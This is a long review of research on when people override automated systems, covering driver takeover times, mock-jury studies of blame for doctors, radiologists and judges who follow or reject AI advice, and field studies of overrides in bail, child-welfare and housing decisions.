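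*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Average takeover times under different conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, which gave drivers little reason to hurry, so a long takeover time does not always mean that drivers needed that long. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds on average. People were a full second faster on their second takeover than on their first.

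Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found no consensus on a takeover time that applies to all situations. They cite 1,143 takeovers in real cars reported by four manufacturers, whose average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Individual times vary more than averages do. In a simulator experiment by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), non-urgent takeovers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.

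### Hands on the wheel and understanding the road

A driver can grip the wheel before she knows what is wrong. Liang and colleagues separate physical readiness, such as having hands on the wheel, from the first deliberate steering or braking. They cite evidence that physical readiness takes about the same time in different situations, perhaps because it is mostly reflex. Researchers usually record the first deliberate input when the wheel turns more than two degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10%. Even this input is an imperfect sign of understanding, because a frightened driver can steer or brake that much without having looked in her mirrors.

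Fast reactions can be a bad sign. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, a review of 51 studies, found that shorter takeover times were associated with harder braking and swerving, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. Dangerous situations might cause both the fast reactions and the crashes. But the review also associated urgent requests with longer takeover times, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that urgency shortened them, so the role of urgency is unsettled.

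Liang and colleagues divide the time between the takeover request and the hazard, called the time budget, into the takeover time and a buffer after the driver's first input. In the experiments that led to a recommended budget, the takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer 6.00 seconds. Drivers therefore needed most of the budget after their first input, to steady the car and complete the manoeuvre.

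In an experiment on motorway driving by Dogan and colleagues, which Liang and colleagues include, cars travelled at 110 km/h, or about 31 metres per second. With a four-second warning, drivers took 2.28 seconds on average to respond. In that time a car covers about 70 of the available 122 metres, leaving about 52 metres. Hard braking on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared, takes about 67 metres to stop the car, so a driver who only braked would hit a stationary obstacle at about 50 km/h.

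With an eight-second warning, drivers took 2.80 seconds to respond, which would leave about 159 metres, more than enough to stop. The longer warning worked better in the experiment, but a driver who took more than about 5.8 seconds to respond still could not stop in time.

Averages hide these slow drivers. In another study in the same review, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses, about 18% of these drivers would need more than 5.8 seconds. The situation was not urgent, and some would probably have hurried in an emergency. Still, Martens and Zhang (2020) note in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that collisions come from the outliers.

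The condition for any successful override is therefore

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time to harm,

where the time to act lasts until the action has taken effect. A car braking this hard from 110 km/h needs another 4.4 seconds to stop. The condition applies equally to a benefits officer who has three days before a payment stops and must wait a week for the claimant's file. A designer can meet it by warning the person earlier or by delaying the harm, for example by slowing the car. Very early warnings have a cost, however, because drivers may take them for false alarms and ignore them.

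### From the simulator to the road

In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of Level 2 cars in ordinary use. They examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision (calculated as if neither vehicle changed speed) was lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before it. In takeovers that involved braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch.

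The danger would often have grown for a moment whatever the drivers did, because the gap was already closing and brakes take time to work. The increase is therefore not evidence that they reacted badly, but it does show that a takeover is not complete as soon as the person has control. In most takeovers with braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the automation switched off, usually without waiting for a request.

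These records also include only cases in which somebody took over. If a driver did not notice a hazard before the crash, there may be no takeover to study, so the data cannot be used to calculate the share of hazards that drivers catch.

Simulators can stage the hazards that drivers miss, but they cannot easily recreate the months of uneventful driving beforehand. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), each participant took over nine times, and each request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) describes a more realistic wait of 20 minutes of monotonous driving, still shorter than many commutes. Participants in such studies know that researchers are watching and that a crash cannot hurt them, and they have good reason to expect an alarm. Only five of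 the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled used a real car.

The one-second gain from a single earlier takeover shows how much recent practice can matter. A driver who has not had to take over for a year may be slower than the simulator averages suggest. But she may also have learned which junctions and weather conditions the car handles badly and be ready for them, unlike a participant who first used the system that morning.

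## Mock-jury experiments on who is blamed

A driver who takes over too late may also get the blame for the crash. In the economic models, someone who expects more blame for wrongly overriding a system than for wrongly following it will want stronger evidence before she overrides. Mock-jury experiments try to measure this blame. Participants read a short account of a case in which somebody was harmed, then judge how reasonable, responsible or liable the person who used the system was. The researchers write several versions, which may differ only in what the system recommended and whether the person followed it, and give each participant one at random. If the groups' judgments differ by more than chance would explain, the change in the story must be the cause.

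### Doctors who accept or reject advice

Much of this work builds on an experiment in Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer's *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). In March 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or a non-standard dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

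The experiment tested four models of how jurors might judge liability:

- Under "follow standard care", jurors favour a doctor who gives the usual treatment, whatever the AI recommended. Some legal scholars expected this, and worried that it would deter doctors from using personalised advice.
- Under "follow AI", they favour a doctor who accepts the recommendation, whatever it is.
- Under "follow both", the usual treatment and the AI's support each count in the doctor's favour. A doctor who rejects advice to give standard care has neither.
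- Under the "discretionary" model, neither matters much, and jurors leave the choice to the doctor.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included the doctors because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide a malpractice case. The American and German adults imagined themselves as jurors, and the doctors as medical experts. The average ratings were as follows, with the 2020 figures from Tobia and colleagues:

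| AI's recommendation and doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, an evident misprint on a seven-point scale.)

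Both American samples fit the follow-both model closely. In 2020, following the AI added 1.22 points to the doctor's rating whichever dose she gave, and giving the standard dose added 0.68 points whether or not the AI had recommended it. In 2023, the increases were 0.42 and 0.29. Jurors gave more weight to the AI's advice than to standard practice in both years.

Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that the pattern persisted despite rapid changes in public attitudes to AI. But the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points to 0.71, perhaps because attitudes changed or because the two survey companies recruited different kinds of people.

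When the AI recommended the non-standard dose, doctors received similar ratings whether they accepted or rejected it. In the 2023 American sample, doctors who accepted it scored 0.13 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 points lower to 0.41 higher. In 2020 the difference was clearer, at 0.54 points, though Tobia and colleagues still classed it as small. Giving the standard dose instead did not protect the doctor in either year, contrary to the legal scholars' prediction.

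German lay people gave more weight to the standard dose (about 0.3 points on average) than to the AI's advice (about 0.2). Among German doctors, only accepting the AI's advice had a statistically detectable effect. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the follow-both model describes all three of their groups best, but the follow-AI model fits the German doctors' ratings about as well, and the sample is too small to show which model is better.

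Tacconelli and colleagues also excluded over 40% of their lay participants for not finishing the survey or failing attention checks, although a real jury keeps its inattentive members. Tobia and colleagues excluded about a third of their participants but found the same pattern when they included everyone.

### Radiologists who miss what the software found

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues (2025) studied cases in which a patient or the patient's family sues a radiologist for missing something on a scan. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that 652 participants read about a missed brain bleed and 682 about a missed cancer. Each participant read one of five versions of the case. The table gives the percentage who sided against the radiologist.

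| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, and 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Participants blamed a radiologist significantly more for missing a brain bleed when an AI had found it than when no AI was used. When the AI also missed the bleed, blame did not clearly differ from the no-AI case unless participants learned that the AI's all-clears were rarely wrong. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein calls the extra blame an "AI penalty" and suggests that people tend to think AI is magic and gets everything right.

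Part of the penalty is reasonable, however. If software could find the bleed, it was probably visible on the scan, and the radiologist dismissed a warning about it. Jurors can use the false-alarm rate to judge how seriously she should have taken that warning. Dismissing an alarm is easier to defend if half of all alarms are false.

In the brain-bleed case, telling mock jurors the AI's false-alarm rate removed the penalty. In the cancer case, it lowered the share siding against the radiologist by only 5.6 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance with about 136 people in each group. The researchers tested only error rates that would help the defence. A low rate, such as 5% of the AI's alarms being false, would help the patient's case instead.

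### Reading the scan twice

The same team then tested whether the radiologist's way of working affects blame. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a patient with stroke symptoms whose scan the AI correctly flagged as abnormal. The radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient received t-PA, a stroke drug that can worsen bleeding, and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and in the other she read it twice, first without the AI and then with it.

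After a single reading, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) decided that the radiologist had breached her duty of care. After a double reading, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), the double-reading share is close to the share who blamed a radiologist who had no AI.

Participants may have taken the first reading as a sign of care. But the radiologist missed the same bleed and dismissed the same correct warning in both versions, so requiring a first reading before the AI's result is shown could reduce a hospital's legal risk without helping it catch more bleeds. In the heart-sound experiment described earlier, doctors who had to answer before seeing the AI's advice were no more accurate overall. The mock-jury study also can't separate the effect of looking twice from the effect of forming an opinion before seeing the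 AI's.

### Drivers, handovers and manual modes

People also tend to blame the human when a person and a machine share the driving. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* describes scenarios in which both made a mistake, and respondents were more likely to blame the human, whether the main driver or the backup. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, a 2022 paper, finds that people blame drivers even for crashes they could not reasonably have avoided.

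In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery asked 30 Americans about 16 crashes that happened after an AI instructed the driver to take over. On a scale from 0 (the driver was definitely at fault) to 100 (the AI was), the average answer was 12.5. When Avery replaced the AI on the scale with its developers or the company that built it, the averages were 12.5 and 15.4, from two further groups of 30. The crashes varied in difficulty, in how much recent practice the driver had, and in how long she had been in control. Blaming the driver is fair if she had been driving for half an hour, but less so if she had only moments to react. Participants put more fault on her than on the AI in all 16 crashes.

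In Avery's other scenario, an AI recommends bail of $40,000 for a young Black defendant, when $5,000 would arguably have been more usual, and the judge agrees. The defendant cannot pay and spends a long time in jail before the court dismisses the charges. Auditors later suspect racial bias. Participants rated blame on a scale from 0 (the judge) to 100 (the adviser). The average was 37.6 among the 65 who read about the AI and 46.8, close to an even split, among another 65 who read that the adviser was a human expert.

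Avery attributes the difference to moral capacity. Participants rated the AI's moral capacity far lower than the human expert's, and those who rated an adviser or judge higher also tended to assign them more fault. This correlation is consistent with his explanation but does not prove it.

In a follow-up with 80 people, Avery told half of them about research showing that handovers set the recipient up to fail. That half averaged 49.4, compared with 38.3 for the others. This suggests that expert testimony could change a jury's mind, but participants heard only one side, and the difference was barely statistically significant.

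The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how an operator with little control over a system gets blamed when it fails. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026), however, cites a study by Zhai and colleagues in which people assigned less responsibility to humans as vehicles became more automated, partly because the humans seemed to have less control. It also cites research in which people held the occupants of fully automated cars partly responsible for harm because they expected the occupants to foresee it.

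Giving someone a way to intervene may expose her to more blame if blame depends on control. ACSH's *The Illusion of Control* describes experiments with scenarios about autonomous cars, surgical robots, medical diagnosis and financial planning, in which a manual mode shifted blame from the AI to the human. In one part of the research, 97 Americans chose between self-driving cars that were identical except that one had a manual override and cost 10% more. A buyer who pays for the override may therefore be blamed more after a crash. The same could happen to an employee whose manager adds an override button but gives her no time to use it.

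### Sharing a task with an AI

In the driving and bail cases, the person had a definite last chance to prevent the harm. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) tested a situation without one. Across four studies, 1,801 people read about a two-member bank team that made a lending mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. The story didn't show which member had caused it. Participants rated how responsible one human member was, with either an AI or another person as the teammate.

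Participants assigned an employee 7 to 14 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, when the employee's teammate was an AI rather than a human. In some studies they judged someone else, and in others they imagined being the employee. Nyilasy and colleagues found evidence that the effect arises because people see an AI as less autonomous than a human colleague. The effect did not seem to depend on whether people thought the AI had a mind.

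They also argue that the effect is strong enough to overcome people's tendency to excuse themselves, but the results do not quite support this. In the fourth study, participants with an AI teammate gave themselves 55.6 points and gave another employee in the same position 64.1, so they still went easier on themselves. Participants also faced no consequences for accepting blame, since the mistake was imaginary. All four studies concerned bank lending, and the researchers did not register their analysis plans in advance.

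### Judges who depart from an algorithm

*The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) provides the best evidence against the idea that overriding an algorithm brings extra blame. It tests a common worry among legal scholars that a judge who releases a defendant against an algorithm's advice will face a backlash if the defendant reoffends, while a judge who follows the advice can shift blame to the algorithm. In the study's scenario, a judge grants probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian in another drunk-driving crash. In different versions, the judge decides alone or with advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both, and the advice is either probation or prison.

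The first experiment pooled two representative American samples of 923 and 1,842 people. Participants blamed the judge more when she had agreed with the algorithm (by 9% of the scale) or disagreed with it (by 6%) than when she had decided alone. These effects were small, and advice from a probation officer had similar effects. Participants blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they didn't blame the judge any less. In a second experiment with 1,423 people, neither agreeing nor disagreeing with the algorithm significantly changed how much participants blamed the judge.

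Blame varied among participants. When the judge rejected the algorithm's advice, those who trusted experts most blamed her about 33% more than those who trusted experts least. When she followed it, some blamed her for giving up her own judgment, and one participant commented, "they hold the office".

That comment may help explain why the results differ from those in medicine. People may expect a judge to exercise her own judgment and a radiologist to find whatever is on the scan. An algorithm's risk score is also a forecast, whereas the AI in the brain-bleed case had found something that was already there. These explanations are guesses, because no experiment has compared doctors and judges using the same design.

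### When deferring is safer

In the chemotherapy scenario, a doctor who accepts the AI's advice and harms the patient has followed wrong advice. Tobia and colleagues treat a doctor who rejects the advice and harms the patient as having overridden correct advice. The ratings for these two mistakes therefore give a rough estimate of the blame threshold, which is the chance of AI error above which a doctor can expect less blame for overriding the advice than for following it.

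If blame is proportional to how far a rating falls below 7, the 2023 American ratings imply that, when the AI recommends standard care, a doctor receives 1.55 units of blame for wrongly accepting the advice and 2.26 for wrongly rejecting it. A doctor who wanted to minimise blame would reject the advice only if she was more than 59% sure it was wrong. With the 2020 ratings, the threshold is 72%. For non-standard advice in 2023 it is 52%, so blame hardly favours either choice. These figures are crude because juries award damages, which may not be proportional to the ratings.

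The radiology experiments suggest that radiologists face pressure to act on the AI's alarms, rather than to agree with it in general. A radiologist who dismisses a correct alarm is more likely to lose in court, but one who accepts a wrong all-clear gets no clear protection from agreeing with the AI. Acting on a false alarm usually leads to an unnecessary test, which is less likely to result in a lawsuit. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Baird warns that unnecessary follow-up care causes patients anxiety and discomfort and raises everyone's healthcare costs. For a stroke patient, a false alarm could also delay a drug that would have helped. No version of the experiments tested how jurors would judge a radiologist who acted on a false alarm, so the full incentive is unknown.

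Avery's crash studies and the lending studies provide little evidence on whether deferring is safer, because they did not compare a person who followed a system with one who overrode it. A manual mode might even encourage people to override the machine if they expect to be blamed for leaving it in control.

### From judgments of fault to verdicts and behaviour

Most participants in these experiments read about a page and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear opposing experts, receive legal instructions and deliberate together. Avery notes that group discussion can push people towards more extreme positions, which might increase the bias against the human operator. Most malpractice claims also settle before trial, although Tobia and colleagues point out that both sides negotiate with the likely verdict in mind.

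The experiments also begin after the patient has been harmed, whereas a doctor has to consider how likely harm is. If she is confident that the AI's standard dose will hurt her patient, rejecting it may reduce her overall legal risk, because a patient who recovers has little reason to sue. Tobia and colleagues make the same point, and add that a high enough risk of harm should outweigh any legal advantage of accepting the advice.

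None of these studies observed a doctor, driver or judge deciding whether to override a real system. Tacconelli and colleagues doubt that doctors mechanically track how jurors would see them, and expect liability to affect doctors indirectly, through hospital policies, professional guidance and insurers. People's beliefs about blame may matter more than what jurors would decide. Ozer and colleagues cite a school therapist who told *The New Yorker* that he would be unlikely to go against an AI's assessment that a student might be suicidal, because of potential liability. A judge with the same fear might follow a risk score she thinks is wrong, even if the public would blame her as much for following it as for overriding it.

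## Records of overrides in courts and public agencies

Mock jurors judge an invented decision after learning how it turned out. Court and agency records cover real decisions, but they often don't include the outcome needed to judge them. In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant may go home until the trial. The court can find out whether he would miss a hearing or be arrested again only if the judge releases him.

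Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants and a judge jails 20 of them. If 8 of the 80 she releases commit misconduct, the misconduct rate among released defendants is 10%. Had she followed the algorithm, the rate would have been 8% if the other 20 had all behaved, and 28% if none had. Nobody can tell from these records alone whether her overrides helped.

### Comparing judges who see similar defendants

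Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, worked around this problem with 37,855 cases from a large city in the mid-Atlantic region. The city's risk tool gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of a new arrest and one for the risk of missing court. It recommended detention for anyone who scored 6 for new arrests, about 16% of cases. Judges took turns on shifts, so defendants were assigned to them largely by chance. The 62 judges saw similar defendants as a result, but some released little more than 70% of them and others over 95%.

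The most lenient judges detain few defendants, so few outcomes are missing from their cases. Angelova and colleagues plotted the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released against that judge's release rate, then extended the line of best fit to a release rate of 100%. They estimated that the misconduct rate would have been 14.7% if every defendant had been released. They repeated this for only the defendants below a given risk score, at a range of scores, to estimate what would have happened if the tool alone had decided whom to release.

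They then compared each judge with the tool at her own release rate. For example, they compared a judge who releases 80% of defendants with the tool releasing the 80% it rates safest. If she overrides the tool only to release more people, and ranks defendants in the same order, the misconduct rate among the defendants she releases will match the tool's. Her rate can be higher or lower only if she disagrees with the tool about who is riskier.

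### What the bail judges' overrides achieved

Judges overrode 18% of the tool's recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain. They jailed about 10% of all defendants against the tool's advice and released about 9% against it, so the overrides changed which defendants were jailed but had little effect on the total number.

The swap raised misconduct among released defendants 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, above what it would have been under the tool at the same release rates. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. The 2.4-point estimate comes from the 2023 working paper. The 90% and 10% figures also appear in the abstract of the version that Angelova and colleagues published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

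The working paper also estimates, with less certainty, that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random which defendants to release. About 15.9% of released defendants misbehaved, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released. This implies that the jailed defendants were the safer group, and that only about 9% of them would have misbehaved. But the 14.7% is uncertain by about two points in either direction, so the rate for jailed defendants could be anywhere from zero to about 20%. The comparison with the tool is more reliable. When Angelova and colleagues extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed either the best or the worst about the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the tool.

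The results were similar when the researchers counted only new arrests, only violent ones, or the estimated cost of each offence to society, which suggests that the judges were not simply pursuing another goal, such as preventing violence rather than missed hearings. The law in this city also required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which makes their bail decisions unusually easy to evaluate. A benefits officer or a doctor usually has several legitimate aims, so an override that looks like a mistake by one measure may serve a different aim.

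### How the better judges used private information

The better and worse judges overrode the tool about equally often, and for defendants with similar scores and criminal records. Angelova and colleagues conclude that the two groups differed mainly in how they used private information. In this court, little of that information came from what a judge saw or heard in person, because judges usually decided from a written report before a video hearing of less than five minutes. The report included facts that the tool ignored, such as whether the defendant was homeless or whether a court officer thought he threatened a victim.

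The worse judges were harsher than the better ones on defendants with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact was a strong predictor of misconduct. They were more lenient towards defendants with an officer's warning on file, which did predict misconduct. After the worse judges heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, their release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, even though the defendants they saw were unrelated to that case and no riskier than before. The better judges' rates hardly changed after such cases.

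In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones reported giving more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and less to race, when deciding whether to demand bail. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges. No other background predicted which judges were better, and neither did years of experience.

For these comparisons, Angelova and colleagues put a judge in the high-skill group unless there was at least a 90% probability that she did worse than the tool, so the group labeled "better" may include some judges who probably did worse. Even so, the group's misconduct rate was on average 1.5 points below the tool's. These judges were also more likely to order supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems. If such conditions work, part of the group's advantage came from helping defendants after release rather than from predicting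 who was dangerous.

The results support letting some judges override more freely than others, but the estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify most of those judges reliably, even with over three years of records.

### A recommendation that added no new prediction

Angelova and colleagues measure whether overrides help, but leave open whether fear of blame affects them. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) comes closest to testing the effect of blame in the field. In Kentucky, a court officer telephoned the judge after each arrest, described the case and could tell the judge whether a points system rated the defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new law began recommending release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and risk was calculated the same way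 as before.

If a recommendation matters only because it conveys the algorithm's prediction, the law should not have changed judges' decisions, since they already had the prediction. If the recommendation also shifts blame away from judges, they have less to fear when someone they release on the legislature's advice commits a crime, so lenient decisions should become more common wherever the recommendation applies. McLaughlin and Spiess's model predicts this kind of effect.

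The rate of lenient decisions for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose about 15 percentage points from 31%, while the rate for high-risk defendants barely changed. Albright also compared defendants on either side of the cutoff between moderate and high risk, where a score of 13 counted as moderate and 14 as high. Before the law, defendants just below the cutoff were 6.5 percentage points more likely to get a lenient decision than those just above it. Afterwards the gap was 12.7 points. The increase of 6.2 points is about 40% of the 16% rate for defendants with a score of 14.

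The law also required judges to consider the risk levels, so this estimate overstates the effect of the recommendation if some judges had been ignoring them. Albright estimated how common this was by comparing defendants on either side of the line between low and moderate risk, who got the same recommendation but different labels. The label's effect was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had already been using risk levels in about 80% of cases. Adjusting for the rest reduces the recommendation's effect to 4.6 to 6.2 points, a 30–40% increase in lenient decisions for these marginal defendants.

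Albright also examined people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors. A "low risk" label could hardly have given the judge new information about them, but the share of lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

These results are strong evidence that a recommendation influences judges beyond the prediction it conveys. The evidence that it does so by reducing blame is weaker, because Albright infers this from the judges' decisions and did not observe what they feared. Judges may instead have felt they should do what the legislature asked. The law also required them to give a reason for overriding the recommendation, though a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. Judges may also have learned from the new law's recommendation that moderate risk was low enough for release, since the rating itself showed only that a "moderate" defendant was riskier than a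 "low" one, not how risky. That explanation fits poorly with the rise among defendants with no risk factors.

The data from before the law also cover less than 12 weeks, so the earlier gap of 6.5 points is imprecise. If blame is the cause, the judges may have been wrong about how people assign it. In mock-jury experiments by Ozer and colleagues, people did not blame a judge less for releasing a defendant on an algorithm's advice.

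Albright's study shows that employers and lawmakers can change how people decide by changing the recommendation, even if the prediction behind it stays the same. But they cannot count on people to follow the recommendation. After the law took effect, judges still demanded money bail in roughly half of the cases where it recommended against doing so. The study does not test whether the additional lenient decisions were good ones.

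### When the child-welfare scores were wrong

A fault in a real system can create the kind of error that researchers plant in laboratory experiments. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied one such fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, software scored each report from 1 to 20, using hundreds of items from public records. It labelled reports "mandatory" if they had the highest risk of a child's removal from home, but a worker could still decline to investigate if a supervisor agreed.

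A technical fault caused some database searches to wrongly return zeros, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen and with what the workers did.

Workers often investigated reports that looked dangerous but that the software had scored too low. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of reports whose true score was higher and around 30% of the others. They were about equally likely to investigate a report that should have carried the mandatory label, whatever score they saw. They did not simply ignore the software, since the investigation rate for reports that deserved the label rose from 58% before the software was introduced to 71% afterwards.

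They were less good at rejecting false alarms. They overrode the mandatory label, by not investigating, for 34% of all reports that carried it and 43% of those that carried it by mistake. By these figures, most of their overrides reversed correct labels unless at least 40% of the labels were wrong, which seems unlikely because most displayed scores were at or near the true value.

The right decision does not always match the correct label, though. The score predicts what may happen to a child, and a worker could have good reason not to investigate a high-risk family, for example because a colleague had visited recently. A report with a true score just below the cut-off might also deserve an investigation, in which case following the wrong label did no harm.

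De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the workers' success partly to their access to the original records as well as the call. The workers had also learned the job before the software arrived. They could read a worrying file and act on it without realising that the software was faulty, which someone who saw only the score could not have done. New recruits who have always had a score to rely on might do worse, but the study could not test this.

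The recalculated scores are also an imperfect standard for judging the workers' decisions. Some differed from the originals because facts on record, such as who was suspected of harming the child, had changed since the call. If an investigation prompted the change, the workers would look more perceptive than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected the scores less than the fault did.

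### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

A trial can avoid many of these problems by deciding at random when a person sees the system's advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses interim data on 1,891 first arrests from such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In each case, a judge chose between cash bail and release on a signed promise. In a random half of the cases, the judge saw the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used risk tool.

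Randomisation also helps with the missing outcomes, because the two groups should contain about the same share of people who would commit no crime if released. If the judge releases more of these people in one group, she must be imposing needless cash bail on fewer of them. The researchers can therefore measure the change in needless bail without knowing which individuals it affected.

The judge went against the tool in just over 30% of cases. She agreed with it 5.6 percentage points more often when she could see its advice, but her decisions did not become measurably more accurate. Even the best rule the researchers found for when to show the advice would have reduced her error rate by only about one percentage point.

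The tool alone would have imposed more needless cash bail than the judge did. Because the tool never decided a case, Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for the difference between its accuracy and the judge's. They found that the judge was clearly preferable if needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who commits another crime. Below that ratio, the data do not show which is preferable.

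The two studies made different comparisons, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the finding that 90% of judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than an algorithm. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm to release as many people as each judge did. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the tool's recommendations without adjustment, and these were harsher than the judge's decisions. A tool may rank defendants well and still recommend bail for too many of them. A judge could then improve on it by being more lenient in general, even if she were no better at telling who was dangerous. The courts, tools and judges also differed, so this may not be the whole explanation.

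The same judge decided cases with and without the tool's advice in the trial, and could have applied what she learned from the advice to the cases without it. That would make the advice look less useful than it was. The interim data also cover only about 40% of the cases.

### When overrides are in short supply

Even a person who knows that an override would help may be unable to carry it out. A caseworker can't move a family into better housing if none is available. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a person with a fixed number of overrides to use over a fixed period. She should use one only if the gain exceeds the value of saving it for later.

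Pokharel and colleagues prove that the best override rate depends on how much the gains from overriding vary in relative terms, not on how large they are. For example, suppose a caseworker has one override to use today or tomorrow. If each day offers a 50% chance of gaining 10 and otherwise nothing, saving the override is worth 5 on average, so she should take a gain of 10 today. Now suppose each day offers a 50% chance of nothing, a 45% chance of gaining 2 and a 5% chance of gaining 82. Saving the override is still worth 5 on average, so she should pass up a gain of 2 today and wait. Her chance of using the override today is 50% in the first case and 5% in the second, although the average gain is the same. Doubling every gain would change neither percentage.

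The researchers compared the model with records of homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014, where caseworkers placed households in emergency shelters or in scarcer transitional housing. The researchers reconstructed the caseworkers' usual practice afterwards with a simple decision tree and counted departures from it as overrides. The caseworkers saw no algorithm, so they were not overriding an automated system, and some of the counted overrides may be cases in which the tree represented the usual practice incorrectly.

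Caseworkers' departures from usual practice varied with the supply of places. When about four more households than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds that a caseworker would send a household to a shelter against the usual practice were 19% lower. The odds of a departure in either direction were 24% higher on Mondays than on other weekdays. The model can explain a rush of overrides early in the week, but Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that a backlog of difficult cases from the weekend can too. Either way, an agency's override rate can change without its system or staff getting better or worse.

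### How to read an override rate

A low override rate may mean that the system is accurate or that nobody is checking it, while staff who override often may be catching many errors or creating them. If a system that answers yes or no is right 90% of the time and staff reverse 18% of its answers, the final accuracy could be anywhere from 72%, if all the reversed answers were right, to 92%, if they included every wrong one. Staff who reverse just 2% of answers could also reach 92%, if all of those answers were wrong.

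The override rate shows whether overrides improve accuracy only at the extremes. If people never override, they correct nothing. If they override more than twice as many answers as the system gets wrong, they must be lowering its accuracy, because they would spoil more right answers than they corrected even if they caught every error. Between these limits, an evaluator also needs the system's error rate and either the catch rate or the false override rate. The evaluator can then calculate the missing rate and apply the override condition.

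Counting how many overrides turned out well is not enough either. In the mid-Atlantic city, the working paper's figures imply that about 71% of the defendants whom judges released against the tool's advice stayed out of trouble, compared with about 86% of those whom both the judges and the tool wanted to release. The judges' overrides were poor because they released riskier defendants while jailing safer ones, and a list of successful releases omits the safer defendants who were jailed.

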